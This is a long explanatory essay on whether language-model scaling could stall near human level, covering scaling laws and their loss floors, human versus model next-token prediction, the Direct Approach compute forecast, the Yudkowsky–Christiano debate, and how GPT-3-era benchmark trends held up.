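The formula for GPT-3's loss contains no term for human ability. *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues more generally that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence". It attributes the level of human intelligence to accidents of evolution, such as how fast neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal. Data centres have neither limit, so if scaling stops somewhere, it would be a coincidence for it to stop just short of human level.

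How much of a coincidence it would be for scaling to stop at human level depends on the width of the human range. Suppose that progress will stop somewhere in the next ten tenfold increases in compute, with each step equally likely. If the human range covers one step, the chance of stopping inside it is 10%, and if it covers four, the chance is 40%. Chess and Go programs took many years to climb from amateur to champion level, so the larger figure is plausible for some tasks. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* points out that even an AI system that never passed the best human at any task would be far more capable than any single expert if it equalled every expert in that expert's own field.

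This reasoning holds only if whatever stops progress has nothing to do with people. According to the imitation argument, it does, because progress slows where human examples run out. If that is right, a bend near the top of the human range would not be a coincidence, and the arithmetic above doesn't apply. Answering the imitation argument requires showing that training would still improve a model after it had matched the people it learned from.

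Scaling would carry on through human level if predicting a text is harder than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives two examples of this difference in difficulty. One is a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The person who wrote the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict its primes. The other is human error, because a predictor has to model a writer well enough to foresee mistakes that the writer makes without trying.

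A critical reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts that the difficulty of predicting text isn't capped at human level but denies that this is much evidence about real models. People have a reason to predict winning lottery numbers, but nobody learns to do it. Many human errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict those may be to copy the thinking that produced them. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text *cannot* make a model smarter than the people who wrote the text.

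Both arguments seem right. The "no special point" argument works well against anyone who says scaling will stop at human level but gives no cause. The imitation argument does give a cause, so settling the matter requires looking at what models learn.

*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments in which people predicted web text less well than relatively small language models. Models therefore passed people at raw prediction early on, and their loss kept falling afterwards, which fits the "no special point" argument. But those small models plainly did not understand text as well as people do, which counts against Gwern's expectation that human-level prediction and human-level understanding would arrive together. The experimental results also count against Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits, which puts people well ahead of the models of 2020.

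### Loss falls, and nobody knows what arrives

The clearest statements of the second view come from a debate in November 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published a conversation about how suddenly AI would advance between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In the online discussion that followed, one reader plotted the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank over time and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The reader thought GPT-3 was impressive but not very surprising.

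Gwern objected that extending the graph doesn't show what models will be able to do, and illustrated this with an imaginary interview with someone who forecasts AI that way. The forecaster can give the perplexity for any future date, but has no idea at what perplexity a model could break into computers, learn a task from a few examples, or earn enough to pay for its successor. Gwern thinks full human level is the only ability that can be identified from the line, and that by then it is too late for this to be useful. This fits the table of losses in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern could fill in the upper rows because models had already reached those losses. For losses below GPT-3's, Gwern asks what will emerge and answers "I don't know."

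Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was partly why he found it hard to bet with Christiano. He was willing to believe that some smooth graph would underlie whatever happened, but predicting the future from it seemed to him like trying to predict the date of the Moon landing from a million years of growth in the human brain.

The complaint came up again in November 2026, when OpenAI published its chart of base-model losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the vertical axis. This criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI had kept the figures on that axis private until then. But outsiders could have made such predictions for models with published losses, and few if any did. The nearest thing in Gwern's essay is a guess that refers to model size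 rather than loss. Judging by eye from the benchmark graphs of 2020, Gwern guessed that models would beat many tests such as WinoGrande (a harder set of pronoun puzzles) by the time they had 10 trillion parameters.

Even a good table of the abilities expected at each loss would go out of date. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz attributes almost all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. Ivanov also found that open-weight models keep improving at a fixed loss, whether the loss is measured on code, web text or a mixture.

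Some evidence supports using loss to forecast capabilities. When Google tested versions of its Meena chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. Raschka finds it fascinating how well OpenAI's losses still match how its models seem to perform in practice. Loss may also be useful even if it can't predict specific capabilities. For decades, engineers could use Moore's law to predict that transistors would keep getting cheaper. They could not have used it to predict the transistor density at which somebody would build a smartphone, but they would have been right to expect large surprises. Loss may likewise be better for predicting whether new capabilities will appear than what they will be.

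### Christiano asks for predictions

Christiano thought the argument would have no substance until both sides recorded their predictions. He wrote that GPT-3 felt much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, but that anyone can say that in hindsight. He was willing to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or the jobs that AI would do. He invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were the wrong ones, and was sceptical of any view that gave its holders nothing to forecast.

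He also explained a way to score a disagreement about how often surprising things happen. If Yudkowsky gave each of several strange events a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%, they could list five such events and wait to see which happened. Assuming the events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.8⁵, or 33%, on Yudkowsky's numbers and 0.95⁵, or 77%, on Christiano's. That outcome would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1, while exactly one event happening would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Without stated probabilities, Yudkowsky could point to the one event that happened and Christiano to the four that didn't, and neither would learn anything from the result.

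Yudkowsky reasonably complained in return that somebody can always find a graph on which a past event lies along a straight line, so people who trust trends also need to say beforehand which graphs will hold. He credited Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with doing so for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The milestones that mattered most to Yudkowsky were also hard to define before they arrived. For example, GPT-3 was useful with only a well-written prompt, but a bet on that would have been difficult to write in 2018.

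Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit for having thought it twice as likely, and no gold medal would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won, but Christiano had already warned that the result would be weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was also weak evidence about AI progress, because the five problems that Google's and OpenAI's models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth, which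 they failed to solve, was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

### Where these views part from the case for a stall

The disagreement comes down to three points:

- Does the loss have a floor, and do the abilities that matter lie above it? The formula fitted to GPT-3 has none, and would let the loss sink towards zero. Christiano expected the GPT-3 trend to bend eventually unless developers changed the data, because text is partly random. The scaling hypothesis needs human-level understanding to arrive before that bend, at a price that somebody can pay. A sceptic needs the bend, or the bill, to come first.
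- What does a flat task mean? Critics who think that models lack some essential part take a flat score as a sign of it. On the S-curve account the same score may belong to an ability that hasn't started to rise, and on the second view nobody can tell which. A task that stayed flat through several more hundredfold increases in compute, with good elicitation, would favour the critics. A late, steep rise would count against them.
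- What has the frontier done since GPT-3? Continued progress counts against a stall from whatever source, but only progress that comes from larger pretraining runs supports the scaling hypothesis itself. The second view is the hardest to test on this record, because it allows abilities to arrive in any order. Someone could refute it by publishing a list of abilities with the loss at which each would appear, and turning out to be right.

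## Does prediction loss have a floor, and where does human level lie on it?

Prediction loss must have a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain passage 80% of writers would continue with "tea" and 20% with "coffee". A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50, and no model can do better. One that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69. Training could remove the extra 0.19, but the other 0.50 is irreducible. Information theorists call it the entropy of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which is exact:

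loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match.

The floor also depends on what the predictor has already read. When a news story reports a winning lottery digit, a predictor that has not seen the draw has an average loss of at least ln(10), or 2.30, on that digit. If the headline has already given the digit, the loss can be close to zero. Extra context never raises the entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, so a model that can read further back has an equal or lower floor. Each floor therefore applies only to a given collection of text, split into tokens in a given way and read with a given amount of context.

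### Three laws without a floor

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) described how loss falls as models grow, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted three formulas.

| Law | When it applies | Fitted constants | Effect of doubling |
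|---|---|---|---|
| L = (N_c ÷ N)^α_N | Text is plentiful, so model size is the limit | N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, α_N = 0.076 | Loss falls by 5% |
| L = (D_c ÷ D)^α_D | The model is large, so text is the limit | D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens, α_D = 0.095 | Loss falls by 6% |
| L = (C_c ÷ C)^α_C | Compute is the limit, and the developer spends it in the best way | C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, α_C = 0.050 | Loss falls by 3% |

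L is the loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). N is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and text positions. D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. Each exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as N, D or C grows. N_c, D_c and C_c are the values at which each formula would give a loss of 1, but they depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

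None of the formulas contains a floor. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their data, which covered six orders of magnitude in model size.

### A contradiction just past GPT-3

The paper also includes a less well-known argument about where the laws would have to fail. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. If text grows that slowly, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below the lowest loss possible under the data law. The table below shows the calculation, using the paper's constants.

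| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens used | Loss promised by the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible, because the predicted loss is lower than any model could reach with that much text. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and concluded that their laws must break down there or earlier. They warned that the numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The warning was justified, because another formula in the same paper starts the token count at 40 billion instead of 20 billion, which moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats.

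They then conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Brown and colleagues used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3, about a third of the compute at the crossing, and the curve fitted to their models gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73. So anyone who took the conjecture literally in 2020 should have expected loss to plateau almost immediately.

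Abilities could have kept improving during such a plateau. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by an amount that no training could remove. The meaningful measure would then be how far a model's loss was above this new floor, and even a small reduction in that distance might mean a large improvement in what the model could do.

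### How more text removed the contradiction

The contradiction arose because the recommended training plan used too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2. By one of their methods, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, about fourteen times as many as were used.

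To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It predicted all 19 parts of a large mixed collection of text better than Gopher did.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it over a run, and the model improves as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds another explanation. It gets close to Kaplan's recommendation from Hoffmann's formula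 by leaving out the same parameters Kaplan and colleagues left out and considering only models as small as theirs. Kaplan's laws described small models fairly well, and the error came from extending them to larger ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave their formula an explicit floor:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term with N is the loss added from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

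We can apply the formula to two models from the GPT-3 series, GPT-3 itself and the 1.3-billion-parameter model that stands in for GPT-2. For the smaller model, the model-size term is 406.4 ÷ (1.3 billion)^0.34, or about 406.4 ÷ 1,255 = 0.32. The training-text term is 410.7 ÷ (300 billion)^0.28, or about 410.7 ÷ 1,635 = 0.25. Adding both terms to the floor gives a predicted loss of 2.26.

| Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Added by limited size | Added by limited text | Loss |
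|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2.26 |
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

By this account, the step from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters removed most of the loss that greater size could remove. A model of unlimited size, trained on the same amount of text, would have lowered the loss by only another 0.06. Chinchilla reached the loss predicted for that unlimited model with fewer parameters than GPT-3. If the amount of text had stayed the same, people who expected growth in size to stop helping much soon after GPT-3 would have been right, but developers avoided that plateau by adding text.

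The 2.00 in the table can't be compared with GPT-3's 1.73, because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and cut it into tokens differently. For the same reason, the match between their floor of 1.69 and Kaplan's conjectured 1.7 is probably a coincidence.

### How firm is the floor?

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also came with a confidence range so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Most of the poor fit came from rounding in the published constants. The rest of it, and the narrow range, came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues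 confirmed. The new fit is:

L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

For the same two models this gives losses of 2.28 and 2.01, almost the same as before. The two fits are close for models that people have trained, but the new floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, a difference of about four times the standard error of the new estimate. This reduces GPT-3's distance from the floor from 0.31 to 0.19.

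Estimates of the floor generally share this weakness. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) subtracts a fitted floor for other kinds of data, such as images, but shows only the full loss for language. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that formulas fitted to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict poorly at other ratios, and that Kaplan's formula does worse than Hoffmann's. The right form for the formula is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas, and on one full set of training runs its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of Hoffmann's.

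Researchers can't settle the question by measuring the entropy of language directly. Estimates converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, say that accurate estimates from ordinary next-token models are currently computationally infeasible. The practical alternative is still to extrapolate. For passages of up to 512 bytes (roughly 500 characters of English), *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) assumes a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while its best public reference model has a loss of 0.638. If that floor is right, only about 7% of the model's loss on these passages can still be removed.

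### How well do people predict text?

People can't beat the floor either, because someone who has read only the same text as the model faces the same entropy. The 2020 forum discussion *Where is human level on text prediction* was about how far above the floor human loss lies.

The discussion began with a question about where human level would lie on the graphs in the GPT-3 paper. One reply cited slides that compared the Penn Treebank perplexities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 (35.8 and 20.5) with a figure of 12 for people. Gwern pointed out that the human figure came from a different collection of text and was estimated indirectly. Researchers had asked people to rate how human sentences seemed, fitted a curve to the ratings of old language models, and extended the curve far beyond them. Gwern instead used LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0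 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had put people at 1 to 2 but cited no source. From these figures, Gwern guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. Halving that loss from 1.73 to 0.86 would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute if the trend held.

Another participant reached the opposite conclusion from the same figure of 1.73. Older studies of printed English suggested that people's loss was at least 0.65 to 1.10 bits per character. Assuming four characters per token, GPT-3's loss came to 0.62 bits per character, which would already put it ahead of people.

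Part of this disagreement comes from units. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern gave people 0.7 bits per character, which looks far better than 1.73 only because 1.73 is in nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their web text, so dividing 1.73 by ln(2) and then by 4.3 gives 0.58 bits per character, slightly better than Gwern's figure for people. The figures come from different texts, so we can't tell from them whether people predicted text better, but they don't support the idea that people were much better.

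The question mattered because the person who started the discussion, like Gwern, suspected that predicting text as well as people do would require human-level intelligence. If GPT-3 already predicted better than people, a model could apparently make up for weak reasoning by memorizing huge numbers of quotations and stock phrases.

In the first experiment of *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues had 60 people read web text one token at a time and guess each next token. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People's unfamiliarity with tokens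 explains part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. People can't give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but they can estimate how much more likely one token is than another. If only three tokens were possible, and someone thought the true one was twice as likely as the second and five times as likely as the third, they would be giving it a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/5), or 59%. Shlegeris and colleagues collected 1,640 such comparisons from 54 people, using a small GPT-2 model to pick plausible alternatives, and estimated the rest of the sum statistically. People again did worse than small models.

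This second result is weaker because it rests on only 120 places in the text, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that some people might match the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

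Human-level prediction loss is probably somewhere around GPT-2's, well above the fitted floors. This is little help in predicting when a model will write or reason as well as a person. A person needs only one good continuation to write a good sentence, while a predictor has to spread its probabilities over all the plausible ones, including those the person would never have chosen.

### How long a text would fool a judge?

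In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) compare models with people by asking how much text a judge must read to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach. If a judge who knows the subject can't tell after reading as much text as a scientific paper contains, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the model can do the work that goes into writing one.

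The length follows from the loss. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each token is for both kinds of writer. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after every token. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by L − E per token, which is the model's distance from the floor. For 90% confidence the odds must reach 9 to 1, and ln(9) is 2.20. A judge who stops at 90% is wrong one time in ten, so the average net movement is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. This gives:

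tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

With Hoffmann's constants, GPT-3's loss is 0.31 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need only about six tokens to tell its text from human writing. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply that length by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a central guess of 53 for this factor, which makes GPT-3's text convincing to a human judge for about 300 tokens.

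By the same reasoning, a model would need a loss within 0.017 of the floor to imitate a typical scientific paper, which Epoch AI takes to be 5,600 tokens long. The table below shows the compute needed with each set of constants.

| Constants from | GPT-3's distance from the floor | Length at which GPT-3 fools a human judge | Compute for a full paper | Training text for a full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
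| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.31 | 300 tokens | 2 × 10³¹ operations | 40 quadrillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.19 | 490 tokens | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 600 trillion tokens |

The two fits give nearly the same loss for GPT-3, but their compute estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Even the smaller of their text estimates far exceeds the tens of trillions of tokens that leading models train on. Barnett and Besiroglu estimated that the largest training run of early 2023 used about 10²⁵ operations, roughly twelve times the compute at Kaplan's crossing. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gave a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations for AI that would transform the economy, and 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper limit.

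Epoch AI combined such estimates with projections of spending, chips and better algorithms. Its median date for AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030. But the slowdown factor came from a poll of Epoch's staff, who put it anywhere from about 10 to 290. Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could measure it, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure who wrote it. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the required length, some of which delayed the median date by decades.

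The result is also meant as an upper bound, because a model may become competent long before its output is indistinguishable from a person's. A Go program, for example, can play far better than any person in a style that experts immediately recognise as a machine's. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, not a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

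For judging whether scaling could stall, the method is more useful than the dates it produces. It defines human level by a standard closer to doing a person's work than to guessing tokens, a skill in which models surpassed humans early. GPT-3 was still far below human level by that standard. But the method assumes that a convincing imitation implies competence, and this assumption is weakest where judges overlook important errors, such as a wrong conclusion in an otherwise well-written paper.

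### Why a floor does not say where progress stops

If the floor is the true entropy of the text, it can't keep models from predicting as well as people who have read the same text. If people predicted better than a fitted floor allows, that would reveal a limit of the models or a mistake in the fit. Experiments so far give no sign that people do.

However, a writer often knows things that the reader does not, as when a chemist reports an instrument's reading. Scaling up the model will not supply that reading. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* similarly argues that if a business task needs a loss below its floor, no amount of scaling will be enough, and the company has to redefine the task. On work that depends on unwritten facts, a model at the floor could therefore still do worse than an ordinary employee. In the chemist's case, giving the model the instrument's output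 would solve the problem without further training.

A loss close to the floor doesn't guarantee ability either. A model whose loss is 0.02 nats per token above the floor may be giving every correct token a probability about 2% too low, which nobody would notice. Or it may predict 199 out of 200 tokens as well as possible and have all of its excess loss on the last one, such as the conclusion of an argument. Its excess loss on that token would be 4 nats, which means giving the right conclusion about 1/55 of the probability it should. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second model can't be trusted to reason.

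Models can also surpass experts on tasks such as mathematics while their prediction loss is still above the floor, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of typical ones. So even if loss has a floor, capabilities could stop improving below, within or above the human range.

Pretraining could become too expensive to scale further long before loss reaches its floor. Halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor takes about 90 times as much compute with Hoffmann's constants, or about 50 times as much with the refitted constants, and each further halving multiplies compute by the same factor again. If the abilities that models lack depend on the last few hundredths of a nat, pretraining could become unaffordable before models gain them, even though loss is still falling. These factors assume the text and training methods of 2022, though, and better data alone has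 since improved models as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have, at least for small models.

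## Which tasks looked flat, and what became of them

Average loss can't show which abilities a larger model will gain, so forecasters in 2020 turned to scores on single tasks. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper lists these scores for all eight models in the series. The scores in this section date from 2020 to 2023. They show how well people could read a trend at the time, and current models may do far better.

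### Four shapes in the GPT-3 results

The table shows the few-shot scores Brown and colleagues reported, in per cent. Each row is one model, labelled with its number of parameters.

| Model | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | WiC | ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 3 | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 49.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 22.0 | 33.5 |
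| 350M | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 43.1 |
| 760M | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 53.0 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 51.3 |
| 1.3B | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 54.9 |
| 2.7B | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.7B | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 53.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 81.3 | 71.3 |
| 175B | 71.2 | 100 | 80.4 | 55.3 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 86.4 | 79.3 |

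On the trivia quiz TriviaQA, every model beat the next smaller one. Addition improved suddenly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 12% of two-digit sums and fewer than 1% of three-digit sums right, while GPT-3 got 100% and 80%. On five-digit sums, GPT-3 scored 9.3% and no other model scored above 0.05%.

In WiC (Word in Context), the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The scores show no trend, and GPT-3 scored 55.3% but only 49.4% on the benchmark's own test server. In ANLI, the model must decide whether a statement about a short passage is true, false or undecided, so guessing scores 33%. People wrote the ANLI questions in three rounds, each time trying to write ones that a model trained on the earlier rounds would get wrong. The only score clearly above chance was GPT-3's in round 3.

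In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks which of four sentences should come next. Scores on both rose quickly and then more slowly. HellaSwag scores rose about 22 points per tenfold increase in model size up to 2.7 billion parameters, and about 9 points per tenfold after that.

The best candidate for a task plateau was the high-school part of RACE, a reading-comprehension exam. The score rose only from 34.3% to 46.8% while the models grew 1,400-fold. A model fine-tuned for the task had reached 90%, so there was plenty of room to improve.

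### Two forecasts from the same numbers

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), a forum post, sorted the benchmarks by the shape of their curves. Its author compared fits formally for a few and judged the rest by eye. Translation and ten other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA, WiC and RACE, seemed to be levelling off. Eight, including TriviaQA and the science quiz ARC, were rising in a straight line. Arithmetic was rising faster than that, and ANLI was unclear. The author concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably gain little from larger models, but warned that eight data points per curve could give only an indication.

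Readers raised objections that still apply to such forecasts. One reader suggested that the flat tasks might turn out like arithmetic, with no improvement until a model was large enough. Another pointed out that scores on LAMBADA and two other "flat" tasks were already close to human level or to 100%, and that a score measured in per cent correct has to level off eventually.

The remaining objection was that translation scores could flatten while translations improved in ways that readers cared about. The usual score, BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches a reference sentence. A reader who worked with Indonesian found that GPT-3 could move between dialects and registers, even though Indonesian made up only about 0.06% of its training text. The same reader found that it could explain the historical references in a Chinese poem it had translated. These abilities would have little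 effect on a BLEU score.

Lukas Finnveden made a more careful forecast in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The method had four steps:

1. Put all scores on one scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the best possible score: (score − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance). With a maximum of 100%, GPT-3's 79.3% on HellaSwag becomes (79.3 − 25) ÷ 75, or 0.72.
2. Average the benchmarks within each of 11 categories, and then average the categories. OpenAI's own average had given each benchmark equal weight. Ten of them were arithmetic tests, which made overall progress seem to accelerate at the end.
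3. Plot the results against each model's prediction loss and fit an S-curve that levels off at the maximum.
4. Use the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed for each lower loss.

Finnveden left ANLI out of the fitted curves because GPT-3 seemed to have "just barely" started to improve on it. Scores in most of the other categories rose at surprisingly similar rates, and GPT-3 did about as well as one would expect from extrapolating from the smaller models.

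Finnveden forecast that scores close to the maximum were at least about three orders of magnitude of compute away. That would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices, enough for about 760 times the compute used for GPT-3. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, and thought five to six orders of magnitude more likely than not would be. The S-curves were a median guess, which Finnveden thought was more likely to be too low than too high.

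These two forecasts differ most in how they treat a slowing curve. *Predictions for GPT-N* took slowing as a sign that increasing model size was ceasing to help. Finnveden expected performance on the same tasks to keep improving, because an S-curve slows on its way to the maximum.

### What became of them

The first good test came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Finnveden compared its scores with the old curves in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, gives four more scores for comparison.

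| Task | GPT-3, 2020 | Forecast in *Predictions for GPT-N* | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 55.3% | Flat | Above chance with PaLM, 2022 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | Flat | 95.3% with GPT-4, 2023 |
| LAMBADA | 86.4% | Flat | Its category rose less than Finnveden's curve with PaLM, 2022 |
| RACE (high school) | 46.8% | Flat | Reading tasks as a group on Finnveden's curve with PaLM, 2022 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.3% | Flat | Common-sense tasks as a group on Finnveden's curve with PaLM, 2022 |
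| ANLI, round 3 | 40.2% | Unclear | Large gains across ANLI with PaLM, 2022 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7% | Unclear | 87.5% with GPT-4, 2023 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.5 | Unclear | 80.9 with GPT-4, 2023 |
| ARC, harder part | 51.5% | Straight rise | 96.3% with GPT-4, 2023 |

(DROP scores measure how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

The shapes of the curves were a poor guide to later progress. GPT-4 made 77% fewer errors than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a supposedly flat task, but only 44% fewer on WinoGrande, where the author had thought scores might keep rising in a straight line. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had also changed its data and training methods and gave the two models different numbers of examples.

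WiC is a clearer case. GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, suggested that the model failed at WiC because it reads text in one direction only or because of its training objective, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. In 2020, a critic could reasonably have cited WiC as evidence that the design lacked something essential. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM rose clearly above chance without either change, which refutes that explanation for WiC. The improvement came between two versions of PaLM, one trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 and the other with about eight times more.

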